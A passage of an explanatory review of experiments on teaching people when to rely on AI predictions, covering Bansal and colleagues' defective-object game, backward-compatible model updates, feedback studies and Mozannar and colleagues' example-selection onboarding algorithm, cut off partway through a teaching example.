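# Teaching people to use AI predictions: experiments on defective objects, question answering, fake reviews and nutrition

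## The shared set-up of the experiments

In an AI-advised decision, an AI system makes a recommendation and a person makes the final choice. For example, a hospital classifier estimates which patients will soon be readmitted, and a doctor decides whom to enrol in a costly outpatient programme. In court, a risk score estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, and a judge decides how to respond. People make the final choice in such settings for legal and ethical reasons, and also because people and machines tend to make different mistakes, so each might catch some of the other's.

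In practice, people often fail to catch the AI's mistakes. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the experimental literature and found that a good AI generally improves people's decisions, but that in the vast majority of cases the person and the AI together still do worse than the AI alone. Complementary performance, where the pair beats both the unaided person and the unaided AI, remains rare. One reason is that people follow the AI when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right. In July 2026, *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* still described users as struggling to form accurate beliefs about how AI systems behave.

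An obvious remedy is to teach people when to follow an AI's prediction and when to overrule it. Several research groups have tried this, mostly with online workers and small artificial tasks, and their experiments share most of their design.

### One decision, step by step

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, split an AI-advised decision into four steps, which repeat for every new case:

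1. A case $x$ arrives, such as a patient's record or an object on a conveyor belt.
2. The AI recommends an action, $h(x)$, which may be wrong.
3. The person accepts the recommendation or overrules it.
4. The person receives a reward. Its size depends on the person's choice, on the best choice (which the person could not see beforehand) and on costs such as time.

The feedback in step 4 lets people learn on the job, but it is often missing outside the laboratory. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, point out that the true outcome of a bail decision can take a long time to appear. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, expect no feedback once people are at work, so they give all of it during onboarding, a training phase that people complete before they start working with the AI. Real-time assistance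 is help, such as predictions or highlighted words, that appears while a person is deciding. An experiment can use onboarding, real-time assistance or both.

How well the person does in step 3 depends on how closely their mental model matches the AI's error boundary. The error boundary separates the cases the AI gets right from those it gets wrong. Bansal and colleagues write it as a function $f$ that takes a case and the AI's recommendation and returns "true" if the recommendation is correct and "false" if not. The mental model is the person's beliefs about when the AI is right. In its simplest form it is also a true-or-false function, $m(x')$, where $x'$ is the part of the case the person can see. Real beliefs come in degrees, and Bansal and colleagues allow that a richer version could return a probability or take the AI's stated confidence into account. The simple version is enough for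 experiments in which people either take the AI's answer or don't.

Deferring means letting the AI's answer stand as the final answer. Mozannar and colleagues turn this into a rule:

$$\text{final answer} = \begin{cases} \text{the AI's answer} & \text{if } r = 1 \\ \text{the person's own answer} & \text{if } r = 0 \end{cases}$$

They call $r$ the "rejector" and treat it as a formal version of the mental model. The name is confusing because $r = 1$ means that the person follows the AI. The rule separates the person's skill at the task from their judgement about the AI, and in principle either can improve without the other changing.

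Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overruling it (replacing its answer with one's own) when it is wrong. A made-up example shows how much this can help. Two hikers, Ruth and Tom, use the same plant-identification app on 100 plants, 80 flowers and 20 ferns. The app names every flower correctly and every fern wrongly, so it is 80% accurate. Without the app, each hiker would correctly name 75% of the flowers and 75% of the ferns. Ruth knows that the app fails on ferns. Tom knows only that it is 80% accurate, so he overrules it on 20 plants that he picks at random.

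| What the hiker does | Flowers right (of 80) | Ferns right (of 20) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the app | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Accepts every answer | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Ruth: overrules it on the ferns | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Tom: overrules it on 20 random plants | 76 | 3 | 79 |

Ruth and Tom use the same app, know the same amount of botany, and overrule the app equally often. But the 20 plants on which Tom overrules it include, on average, 16 flowers and only 4 ferns. He changes four correct answers to wrong ones and corrects three wrong ones, so he does slightly worse than if he had accepted every answer. In general, if the AI's accuracy is $a$, the person's own accuracy is $p$ on every kind of case, and the person overrules a random share $q$ of the cases, the expected accuracy is $(1-q)a + qp$, which can never be higher than the better of $a$ and $p$. Someone who knows the error boundary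 exactly has an expected accuracy of $a + (1-a)p$, which is always at least as high as either.

A false belief can be worse than ignorance. If Tom wrongly believed that the app fails on yellow flowers, and 20 of the flowers were yellow, he would overrule it on those 20 and finish with 75, no better than he would do without the app.

Ruth relied on the app appropriately on all 100 plants and still got five ferns wrong, because she knew the app's answers for them were wrong but didn't know the right ones. If there had been only two possible answers, she could have picked the other one. A final score therefore depends on both how well someone judges the AI and how well they do the task when they don't rely on it.

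### Three things to learn

Ruth could also have done better by studying ferns or by learning how the app works. If she had learned, for instance, that it goes by the shape of the petals, she might have worked out that it would be useless on ferns, which have none. Or she might have started using petal shape herself and become better at identifying flowers without the app.

A person can therefore learn where the AI errs, what patterns it uses, or how to do the task itself, and a higher score with the AI switched on is not enough to tell which kind of learning produced it. Someone who has learned only where the AI errs is no better at the task without it, while someone who has learned only the task may still accept bad recommendations out of habit. Knowing the AI's patterns can help with both problems, but only as far as the patterns are sound, because a student who copies all of them also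 copies the AI's mistakes.

The four best-known experiments differed on exactly this point.

In the defective-object game of Bansal and colleagues, an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on a simulated assembly line were defective. Players either accepted its verdict or pressed a button to get the right answer. A random process decided which objects counted as defective, so practice could not teach players to spot defects, only to recognize where Marvin erred.

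In Mozannar and colleagues' question-answering experiment, participants read passages from Wikipedia and either answered a question about them or let a simulated AI answer. The AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. This study, too, taught participants where the AI errs. In its mathematical model, people's own skill at answering stays fixed.

Lai and colleagues asked people to judge whether a hotel review came from a real guest or from someone paid to invent the stay. Their tutorials taught the patterns that a trained model uses. For example, the word "Chicago" counts towards a review being fake, because people who imagine a stay in a Chicago hotel tend to name the city instead of particular places in it. The researchers hoped that people would learn the task from these patterns and correct the spurious ones as they went. The tutorials were poorly suited to showing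 where the model errs, because the model had classified all the selected teaching examples correctly.

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, showed participants two meals and asked which contained more of a given nutrient, such as fat or fibre. The researchers told participants that the AI was right "most of the time but not always", but they had simulated one that was always right. Participants therefore had no error boundary to discover and could learn only about nutrition. The researchers measured incidental learning, which means getting better at a task as a by-product of doing it with help.

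Only two of the four experiments trained people in when to overrule an AI. The other two bear on that question indirectly, because a person who knows more about fake reviews or nutrition has a better chance of noticing a bad recommendation. The nutrition experiment could not test whether people would then reject it, because its AI never made a bad recommendation.

### Why every decision had a score

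All four tasks had a ground truth, a recorded right answer against which the researchers could score each decision. This depends on the near absence of two complications that are common in working life.

One is information asymmetry, where the person and the AI see different information about the same case. A property website might estimate the price of a house from its floor area and year of construction, while a visitor can smell damp in the cellar. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, use the term "unobservables" for features like the damp, which affect the outcome but are not available to the model. They add that people are often unsure which information only they have. The AI can also have information that the person lacks, as Hemmer and colleagues note, such as when a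 car's driving assistance uses laser sensors that the driver cannot read. The term "information asymmetry" is older than today's AI. *Judgmental Versus Statistical Prediction*, a paper in the journal *Psychological Science*, applied it to people and statistical models, and proposed that their relative accuracy depends partly on whether both have the same contextual information. Information asymmetry is separate from a difference in ability, where two parties reach different answers from identical data because they process it differently. Differences in ability were common in the four experiments.

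The other complication is target mismatch, where the AI predicts something other than what the decision-maker cares about. For example, a streaming service predicts which film a viewer will click on, but the viewer wants one worth finishing. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, give more serious examples, such as health-care models that predict the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for medical need. They write $Y^*$ for the outcome people care about and $Y$ for the proxy in the records. Researchers who score decisions against $Y$ assume, usually without saying so, that $Y$ and $Y^*$ are the same.

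If the AI's prediction and the person's decision answer the same question, and both are based on the same information, then every decision falls into one of four categories, depending on whether the AI was right or wrong and whether the person followed or overruled it. The researcher can count the decisions in each category and call the result appropriate reliance or the lack of it.

Target mismatch makes the count of mistakes unreliable. A doctor who overrules a prediction of low cost because the patient is plainly ill will count as mistaken if the patient's bills stay low, even if the decision was good. Information asymmetry is a smaller problem. Holstein and colleagues hid some features of houses from a model, asked people to predict the sale prices with the model's help, and could still measure everyone's accuracy against the actual prices. But it is harder to say which recommendations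 a person should have overruled. The visitor who smells damp has a good reason to reject the website's estimate, but that reason isn't in the data, so no lesson drawn from the data could have taught it to her.

The laboratory tasks were also convenient because the correct answer, such as how much protein a meal contains or whether a review is fake, did not depend on what anyone decided. Guerdan and colleagues call such tasks decision-independent and contrast them with settings in which the decision shapes the outcome or determines whether anyone observes it. For example, courts learn whether a defendant is re-arrested on bail only if a judge grants bail.

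*Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023), which reports a training experiment on child-maltreatment screening, observes that earlier research had kept to tasks in which the ground truth maps cleanly onto both the AI's target and the person's goals. This is a fair description of the four tasks, but it is only approximately true that the person and the AI had the same information. In the defective-object game, the AI, Marvin, had access to every feature that players could see and to others that they could not. Two objects that looked identical to a player could therefore differ for Marvin, and Bansal and colleagues list this kind of mismatch among the reasons why an AI's errors can look random to the person working with it. Players had no information about an object that Marvin lacked, so they never had extra knowledge that would justify overruling it, and because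 the researchers had set Marvin's errors themselves, the researchers could work out the best choice in every round.

In the question-answering task, it is hard to say what information the AI had, because the researchers had programmed it to be right or wrong by topic, regardless of the passage. They had also deleted a supporting sentence from each example to make the questions harder for people, but a football fan could still fill the gap from memory. The fake-review task comes closest to the ideal, since people and models both worked only from the text of the review.

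## Learning an AI's errors by trial and feedback: the defective-object game

The defective-object game tests only whether players know when the AI is wrong. The correct labels are random, so players, unlike inspectors in a real factory, can't tell whether an object is defective by examining it. Bansal and colleagues ran the game on CAJA, an open-source platform for experiments of this kind. In each round, the player sees features of one object, such as its shape, colour and size, and the label given by Marvin, the AI. She either accepts the label or presses "compute" to get the correct one, and then sees what her choice earned.

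Unlike the labels, Marvin's mistakes followed a pattern. In one version of the game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else, so a player who worked this out could press "compute" for the small circles and accept Marvin's recommendations for the rest.

Bansal and colleagues hired 25 players for each condition through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them an average of $20 an hour. They then discarded the worst-scoring quarter to remove people who had clicked carelessly. But an attentive player who never discovered the rule would also score badly, so the results describe the more successful players, about 19 per condition, and probably overstate how well an ordinary group would learn.

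### What accepting is worth

A player gained 4 cents for accepting a correct label and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. Pressing "compute" earned nothing. (It stands for a person doing the task perfectly, but at a cost in time that cancels out the benefit.) If $p$ is the chance that Marvin is right about an object, the average return from accepting, in cents, is

$$4p - 16(1-p) = 20p - 16,$$

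which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than 0.8. One bad acceptance cancels four good ones. Bansal and colleagues chose the heavy penalty to imitate decisions in which mistakes are costly.

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), a companion study with the same payoffs, Marvin initially labeled 80% of the objects correctly. A player who accepted every label would therefore break even on average, as would one who always pressed "compute". Apart from luck, players could make money only by learning something about Marvin's mistakes. A player who knew the error boundary would accept the 80 correct labels in every 100 and earn 320 cents.

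### What makes errors hard to learn

Bansal and colleagues varied two properties of the error boundary and one of the task.

Parsimony is the simplicity of the rule that describes the AI's errors. Each rule joins conditions with "and" and alternatives with "or". "Small and circle" is one conjunction (a group of conditions that must all hold) made of two literals (single conditions). "Red and square, or small and circle" has two conjunctions, so it is less parsimonious.

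Stochasticity is the extent to which the AI's errors depart from the rule. The boundary is non-stochastic if Marvin is wrong about all small circles and nothing else. If Marvin gets some small circles right, even a player who knows the rule can't always predict when it will err. A real AI can err this way because its designers chose a simple model that gets some borderline cases wrong, or because the outcome itself is partly random.

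Dimensionality, the number of features that describe each object, matters because a player doesn't know beforehand which features are relevant. Suppose every feature has two possible values and the player knows that the rule is a single conjunction of two literals. With three features there are 12 such rules, and with six there are 60. If the rule might combine two of these conjunctions, even three features allow 66 pairs.

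### How players learned

The main measure was simple regret, the difference between what a player earned in a round and what she would have earned if she had known the error boundary. Accepting a wrong label added 16 cents of regret, and pressing "compute" when Marvin was right added 4. Average regret fell over the rounds, so players learned. It was highest early in the game, in rounds where Marvin was wrong.

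Bansal and colleagues also followed one worker through a game in which Marvin failed on small circles and colour was irrelevant. She accepted a wrong label for a small red circle, lost 16 cents, and afterwards pressed "compute" for small red circles. But she started overruling Marvin on small blue circles only after several more losses. Then she mistakenly accepted a label for a small red circle, a case she had seemed to understand long before. After that she treated all small circles alike and played perfectly. Most of her mistakes came before round 45.

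The researchers inferred her beliefs from her clicks, but the interpretation is plausible. They call her early belief "over-fitted" because it covered only some of the objects on which Marvin failed. An "over-generalized" belief covers too many, such as the belief that Marvin fails on everything small. Under these payoffs, an over-generalized belief costs 4 cents for each small square that the player needlessly checks, while an over-fitted belief costs 16 cents for each small blue circle that she wrongly accepts, so a sensible beginner would start with a broad suspicion and narrow it down.

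She improved in jumps, which a smooth average curve hides. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) found a similar pattern in *The Belief Update Gate*, using data from 240 people who worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 trials, participants learned whether the AI had been right and then estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases they didn't change their estimate. When they did, they changed it by nearly as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, would prescribe.

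Someone whose estimate didn't change may still have learned something. Under the formula that Biswas and colleagues used, a person who believes the AI is right 80% of the time, and gives that belief the weight of ten earlier observations, should go up to 82% after a success and down to 73% after a failure. Many people wouldn't bother to report a change of two points. The estimates also concerned the AI's general accuracy, whereas Marvin's players had to learn which objects it got wrong.

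### Complex rules and extra features

Players earned less when the rule had two conjunctions than when it had one, and generally earned less as the number of visible features rose. Both results are to be expected, because more conjunctions and more features allow more possible rules. Bansal and colleagues gave different players equivalent rules built from different features, such as "red and square" for one and "blue and circle" for another, so that an eye-catching feature wouldn't distort the comparison.

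The effect of extra literals is harder to interpret. With a single conjunction and a fixed number of features, scores rose as the rule gained literals, even though a longer rule is less parsimonious. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors becoming more specific. However, the full version of the companion study, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), found that workers formed a mental model more easily when the rule had fewer literals. The two findings may be compatible, because a total score depends on more than learning. "Small, blue and circle" describes fewer objects than "small and circle", so a player who never discovers the longer rule may encounter fewer of the AI's errors.

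Bansal and colleagues suggest that developers should sometimes choose a slightly less accurate AI if its errors are easier to learn. They add that a tool for recording errors might help people cope with a more complex boundary. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) makes a related economic argument that an AI can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if its reliability varies from task to task and users can't tell where it is reliable.

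### Why noise was so damaging

In the noisy conditions, Marvin's errors followed the rule only partly. When the errors were one-sided, Marvin was always right about objects outside the rule but was sometimes right about objects inside it as well. When they were two-sided, it could also be wrong outside the rule. The payoff formula gives the average return from accepting in each condition:

| Chance of error outside the rule | Chance of error inside the rule | Accepting outside the rule (cents) | Accepting inside the rule (cents) |
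|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | +4 | −16 |
| 0% | 85% | +4 | −13 |
| 0% | 70% | +4 | −10 |
| 15% | 85% | +1 | −13 |

The best policy in every row is to accept the AI's prediction outside the rule and press "compute" inside it. The share of workers who chose the best action rose to 100% over time with one-sided errors, but stayed close to 50% with two-sided errors.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that people find two-sided error boundaries hard to learn. That is probably true, but the payoffs could also explain their result. In the two-sided condition, accepting an object outside the rule earned 1 cent on average instead of 4, because an AI that is right 85% of the time is only slightly above the 80% needed to break even. A player who gave up on Marvin and always pressed "compute" would do badly on the researchers' measure but earn only a cent less, on average, for each object outside the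 rule.

A player would also have had difficulty learning that accepting was worthwhile. Each acceptance outside the rule either gained her 4 cents or lost her 16, with an average gain of 1 cent and a standard deviation of about 7. She would need to accept roughly 200 such objects before her average winnings were two standard errors above zero, the usual threshold for ruling out luck. Even someone who had guessed the rule correctly had little evidence that acting on it would make money.

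The experiment therefore can't separate an inability to learn the boundary from the lack of a good reason to use it. A lower penalty for wrong acceptances would have helped. At 4 cents instead of 16, accepting would have earned 2.8 cents on average outside the rule and lost 2.8 cents inside it, so participants would have had a reason to learn both when to accept and when not to.

The same caution applies to one of the one-sided results. When Marvin erred on 70% of the objects inside the rule, fewer than half of the workers trusted it in many rounds where it was right. Bansal and colleagues take this as a sign that noise hinders learning, but some of that distrust may have been wise. Accepting Marvin's label for an object inside the rule lost 10 cents on average, so a player who knew the rule should have refused all of those labels, including the 30% that were right.

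Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, ran a similar experiment with balanced incentives. They showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots and its stated confidence. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants couldn't check the answer and had only the AI's confidence to predict whether it was "correct" or "wrong". They earned 1 cent for each correct prediction and saw the result immediately. The AI was right half the time. When higher confidence meant higher accuracy, participants' success rate rose from 62% in the first ten trials to 86% in the last ten. They did equally well when the AI systematically overstated or understated its confidence.

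This pattern was also mildly noisy, so even a perfect observer would have been right 97% of the time. The experiment shows that people can learn an imperfect pattern when the pay gives them a reason to, but not that they could cope with Marvin's two-sided errors, where about 15% of the objects on each side of the rule were exceptions.

### Patterns that contradict expectations

Nobody begins the game with an opinion about small circles. People do have expectations about real AI systems, and Li and Steyvers tested what happens when such an expectation is false. In one condition they reversed the signal, so that the AI was more likely to be right when it reported low confidence. Average success rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of the participants failed to learn the pattern, compared with less than 15% in each of the other conditions. ("Learning" here meant getting more than 60% right in the last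 20 trials.)

To explain the difference, Li and Steyvers fitted a model of how each person turned the AI's confidence $c$ into a personal estimate $v$ of the chance that it was right:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is the person's general trust in the AI, and $w$ is how much weight they give to its confidence. After each trial, both shift in proportion to the gap between $v$ and the actual result (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). People began with a positive $w$ because they assumed the AI was more likely to be right when it was confident. In the reversed condition, the successful learners ended with an average $w$ of −2.15 and the others with 0.01. The others had learned to ignore the AI's confidence but hadn't realized they could use it in reverse.

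Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) also predicted that violated expectations would matter, but found little sign of it in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids did not differ significantly between participants who saw the tool fail on easy diagrams (23 cents) and those who saw it fail on hard ones (25 cents).

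The two studies measured different things. A bid reflects how useful a person thinks the tool is, so people can lower their bids after seeing errors without noticing any pattern in them. Li and Steyvers' participants had to predict individual errors, which is closer to what Marvin's players did. Anthis and colleagues suggest separating how well an AI's pattern of errors matches people's expectations from how clearly people perceive the pattern. For example, failures on all the easy diagrams are surprising, but they are just as easy to spot as failures on all the hard ones. *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026) still noted that little research had compared different patterns of AI error.

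### When an update makes the mental model wrong

A person's mental model of an AI can also become wrong when developers update the system. In the companion study, Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has learned that a readmission classifier with 95% accuracy is reliable for elderly patients. The developer replaces it with one that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor may then make worse decisions by continuing to trust the predictions for those patients.

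The study borrows the term "backward compatible" from software engineering, where it describes an update that still works with older programs. An update to an AI is compatible with a person's mental model if, for every case in which the person trusts the AI and the old version was right, the new version is right too. Developers can't track the beliefs of every user, so Bansal and colleagues also define a compatibility score, which needs only the two versions, $h_1$ and $h_2$:

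$$C(h_1,h_2) = \frac{\text{number of cases that both versions get right}}{\text{number of cases that the old version gets right}}$$

A score of 1 means that the update introduces no new errors.

They tested the idea with Marvin over 150 rounds. After round 75, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some players the update was compatible, so a Marvin that had failed on blue squares might now fail only on small blue squares. For others it was incompatible, and Marvin now failed on objects it had previously labelled correctly. Compatible updates raised players' earnings, but incompatible ones lowered them below what players earned with the old, less accurate Marvin, because players had to relearn when Marvin was wrong.

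A calculation with the game's payoffs shows how large the damage can be. Suppose that a player has fully learned the old boundary, and that the updated Marvin is wrong about 15 objects in every 100. In the worst case, all 15 are objects that the old version got right. The average earnings per 100 objects, in cents, are then:

| What the player does after the update | No new errors | All errors are new |
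|---|---|---|
| Follows the old rule | 320 | 20 |
| Accepts everything | 100 | 100 |
| Follows the new rule | 340 | 340 |

In the worst case, a player with detailed but outdated knowledge earns less than one who accepts every AI recommendation. The compatibility score in that case still seems high, at 65/80, or about 81%.

Ordinary training does not produce compatible updates. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000, to predict reoffending, death in hospital and failure to repay a loan. The larger training sets always improved performance, but compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest came from a simple model of hospital deaths, where the new version got 60% of the old one's correct cases wrong. As a remedy, they changed the quantity that training minimizes:

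$$L_c = L + \lambda_c D$$

Here $L$ is the usual penalty for errors, and $D$ is the same penalty counted only on cases the old version got right. With $\lambda_c = 1$, a new error carries twice the penalty of an old one. Raising $\lambda_c$ made updates more compatible. Small increases reduced accuracy only a little, while larger ones reduced it more noticeably.

Language models have the same problem, usually on a smaller scale. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was replaced with version 3.5, 4.8% of the previously correct judgements became wrong under one prompt and 11.5% under another. In Marvin's game, if 11.5% of the labels that a player had learned to accept became wrong, her earnings would fall from 320 cents to 136 per 100 objects. It is also hard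 to warn people which answers will change. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for clues available while a model is answering and found none that works universally.

Players of Marvin's game found new errors quickly because every bad acceptance cost them money, but people at work may take longer. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that users are slower to correct their mental models when they can't see how an AI's reasoning has changed between versions, a problem it calls "update opacity". *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting an AI after an update had made it worse. It also cites evidence that merely announcing an update can help restore trust after failures, but users can't learn from such an announcement where the new errors are.

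### How much depends on the feedback

Of the game's features, feedback after every decision is the one people are least likely to get at work. Holstein and Satzger (2025), in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, distinguish a person's understanding of the subject, of how the AI processes information, and of what the person and the AI each do better. They propose that feedback on performance drives the third kind of understanding, but their paper is conceptual and includes no experiment.

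In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer reasoning questions, discuss five of them with a language model, and then change their answers if they wished. Some participants had a model that always argued for the right answer, and others had one that always argued for the wrong answer. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the helpful model 67% of the time and on the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they relied on the helpful model 38% of the time and on the unhelpful one 48% of the time. So participants who weren't told the right answers failed to learn even the simplest error boundary, that the model is always wrong.

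Feedback may not be enough when an AI's errors arise naturally. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) gave 45 people a task much like Marvin's, but with a real AI that translated spoken French into English. For each sentence, participants could accept the translation or give up points for a perfect one. A separate program then tried to answer a question from the resulting text, and participants lost points if a bad translation made it fail. Over the 16 questions, regret fell for people with intermediate or fluent French but rose for those with only basic French, who began requesting perfect translations more often than they needed to. Each group had only 13 to 18 people, and knowing French let people check a translation directly, which no player could do with Marvin's labels.

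Participants quickly learned to distrust translations that sounded incomplete or unnatural. They were much worse at using the topic, even though they knew that every passage was about sports or science and most of the mistranslated ones were about sports. Han and colleagues suspect that people had trouble recognizing a passage's topic during the task because the screen had no topic label. In Marvin's game, the features that mattered were always visible.

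## Teaching with selected examples: passage-based question answering

Marvin's players learned where it errs by suffering the consequences, often more than once. A teacher who already knows an AI's errors could spare people much of this by going through a few well-chosen cases with them before work begins. Mozannar and colleagues built their onboarding phase on this idea. An algorithm picks the cases, and the trainee works through each one in four stages.

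To pick instructive cases, the algorithm needs a model of what a person will conclude from them.

### What a person takes from an example

Suppose the AI sees a case as $x$ and the person sees it as $z$. The AI would answer $\pi(x)$, the person alone would answer $h(z)$, and the right answer is $y$. As before, $r$ is 1 if the person defers and 0 if not. If $\ell$ is the penalty for an answer, such as 1 for a wrong one and 0 for a right one, the average loss is

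$$L=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(z)\,\ell(\pi(x),y)+(1-r(z))\,\ell(h(z),y)\,\big]$$

Onboarding is supposed to lower $L$ by changing only $r$. Mozannar and colleagues don't change the AI, and they hold $h$ fixed because they have in mind experts who already know their job.

Their account of how $r$ changes draws on research in cognitive science, which suggests that people make complex decisions by recalling similar experiences. In the model, a trainee remembers each teaching example $z_i$ together with its lesson $r_i$ (defer or don't) and a sense of how widely the lesson applies. When a new case $z$ arrives, the trainee recalls every example that resembles it closely enough:

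$$B(z)=\{\,i : K(z,z_i)>\gamma_i\,\}$$

Here $K$ measures similarity and $\gamma_i$ is the "radius" of example $i$. (Despite the name, it is a minimum similarity, so a larger $\gamma_i$ means a smaller region.) The trainee then decides as follows:

$$r(z)=\begin{cases}\text{the lesson with most support in } B(z) & \text{if } B(z)\neq\varnothing\\ g_0(z) & \text{if } B(z)=\varnothing\end{cases}$$

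If the recalled lessons disagree, the trainee weights each in proportion to its example's similarity to the new case. A trainee who recalls nothing similar uses $g_0$, their habit from before training, such as deferring whenever they doubt their own answer.

Much depends on the radius, which is how widely a person applies the lesson from an example. A hiker who has watched the plant app misname a piece of bracken could conclude that the app fails on bracken, on ferns, or on all plants without flowers. The example fits all three conclusions. Researchers can't observe which radius a person chooses, so the training is meant to influence that choice by showing people how far each lesson extends.

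### How the algorithm chooses

The algorithm uses a collection of past cases with known answers. For each case, it computes the right lesson, which is to defer to the AI unless the person's expected loss is lower than the AI's. This requires an estimate of how often people err on each kind of case, but not their actual answers.

The algorithm starts with no teaching examples. At each step it tries every remaining example with every possible radius and adds the combination that would most reduce the simulated trainee's loss over all the past cases, $L(D)$, where $D$ is the set of examples and radii chosen so far. A region is allowed only if a large enough share of the cases inside it have the same right lesson as the example at its centre:

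$$\frac{\text{cases in the region with the same right lesson as the example}}{\text{all cases in the region}}\;\geq\;\alpha$$

With $\alpha=1$ a region can have no exceptions. With $\alpha=0$ there is no restriction.

A procedure like this, which takes the biggest immediate improvement each time, is called greedy, and it can miss the best combination. Suppose an untrained person would make ten mistakes, numbered 1 to 10, and there is time for two examples. Example A would correct mistakes 1 to 6, example B would correct 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8, and example C would correct 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. The greedy procedure takes A first because it corrects the most mistakes. Adding either B or C then corrects only two more, for a total of eight, whereas B and C together would have corrected all ten.

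Mozannar and colleagues prove a limit on how much the greedy choice can cost. If $D_m$ is the greedy set of $m$ examples, $D^*$ is the best possible set of that size and $L(\varnothing)$ is the loss without teaching, then

$$L(D_m)\;\leq\;\Big(1-\frac{1}{e}\Big)L(D^*)+\frac{1}{e}\,L(\varnothing)$$

Since $1-1/e$ is about 0.63, the greedy set achieves at least 63% of the best set's improvement. If people make 40 mistakes without teaching and the best set would reduce this to 10, the greedy set leaves at most 21.

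The proof starts from the best set of $m$ examples. Adding all of them would close the whole gap between the current loss and the best achievable one, so at least one of them must close at least $1/m$ of it. The greedy step does at least as well as that example, so it leaves at most $1-1/m$ of the gap. After $m$ steps, the gap is at most $(1-1/m)^m$ of its original size, which is less than $1/e$.

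This argument works only if examples have diminishing returns. Adding an example must never do harm, and it must help a small set at least as much as it helps any larger set that contains the small one. To guarantee this, Mozannar and colleagues assume "radius consistency", which corresponds to $\alpha=1$. Every past case inside a region then has the same correct lesson, so a new example can correct decisions but never make them worse. If regions could contain exceptions, a lesson about ferns might lead the trainee to reject some correct answers, and a later example might be valuable only because it corrected those mistakes.

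The proof also assumes that trainees adopt exactly the radius they are shown and judge similarity as the algorithm does. It therefore shows that the algorithm chooses examples well for trainees who meet these assumptions, but not how closely real people meet them.

Simulations give some idea of how much these assumptions matter. Mozannar and colleagues created artificial trainees who were more accurate than the AI but deferred to it too often. Without teaching, the trainees' accuracy was 16.7 percentage points below that of an ideal decision-maker, who always chose between the trainee's answer and the AI's according to which was less likely to be wrong. Thirty examples reduced the gap to 6.4 points. When the trainees misjudged the radius, the gap was 9.7 points. When the algorithm didn't know which cases the trainees tended to get wrong, the gap was 13.5 points, and most of the benefit of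 teaching was lost.

In another simulation, with small photographs, four examples raised accuracy from 91.0% to 96.3%. The best possible choice of when to defer would have achieved 97.9%. A simpler method that picks typical images from different parts of the collection reached 94.6% with four examples but had caught up by fourteen. Careful selection seems to matter most when there is time for only a few examples. Both simulations ran the algorithm with $\alpha=0$, to which the guarantee does not apply.

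### Questions that need two paragraphs

For the experiment with real people, the researchers needed a task hard enough for an AI's help to be useful. In *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) had collected about 113,000 questions by showing online workers pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and asking them to write questions that required both to answer. These questions are called "multi-hop" because the reader has to combine facts from different places.

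One of them asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of the album *Apple*. The paragraph about Mother Love Bone identifies him as Andrew Wood. The other paragraph, about the album *Return to Olympus*, connects Wood to the answer, Malfunkshun.

Mozannar and colleagues removed the yes/no questions. They then deleted one random supporting sentence from the passage for each remaining question, but never a sentence that contained the answer. If they had cut the sentence connecting Wood to Malfunkshun, a reader would still see the name Malfunkshun but could only guess between it and Pearl Jam, the only other band in the passage.

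Answers receive an F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. If $P$ is the share of the words in the response that belong to the right answer, and $R$ is the share of the right answer's words that appear in the response, then

$$F1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Someone who writes "Fort Richardson" when the recorded answer is "Fort Richardson, California" has $P=1$ and $R=2/3$, and scores 0.8, or 80 on the researchers' 100-point scale. Yang and colleagues found that online workers averaged 91.4 on the original passages.

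### Four stages for each example

One of the teaching examples concerned two genera of plants. It shows how the training worked:

1. The worker takes a test question. The passage describes *Nothoscordum*, a genus of New World plants in the onion tribe, and *Callirhoe*, which is native to the prairies and grasslands of North America. The question asks which of them is native to more continents. The worker can highlight an answer in the passage or press a button labelled "Let AI answer for you", without seeing what the AI's answer is.
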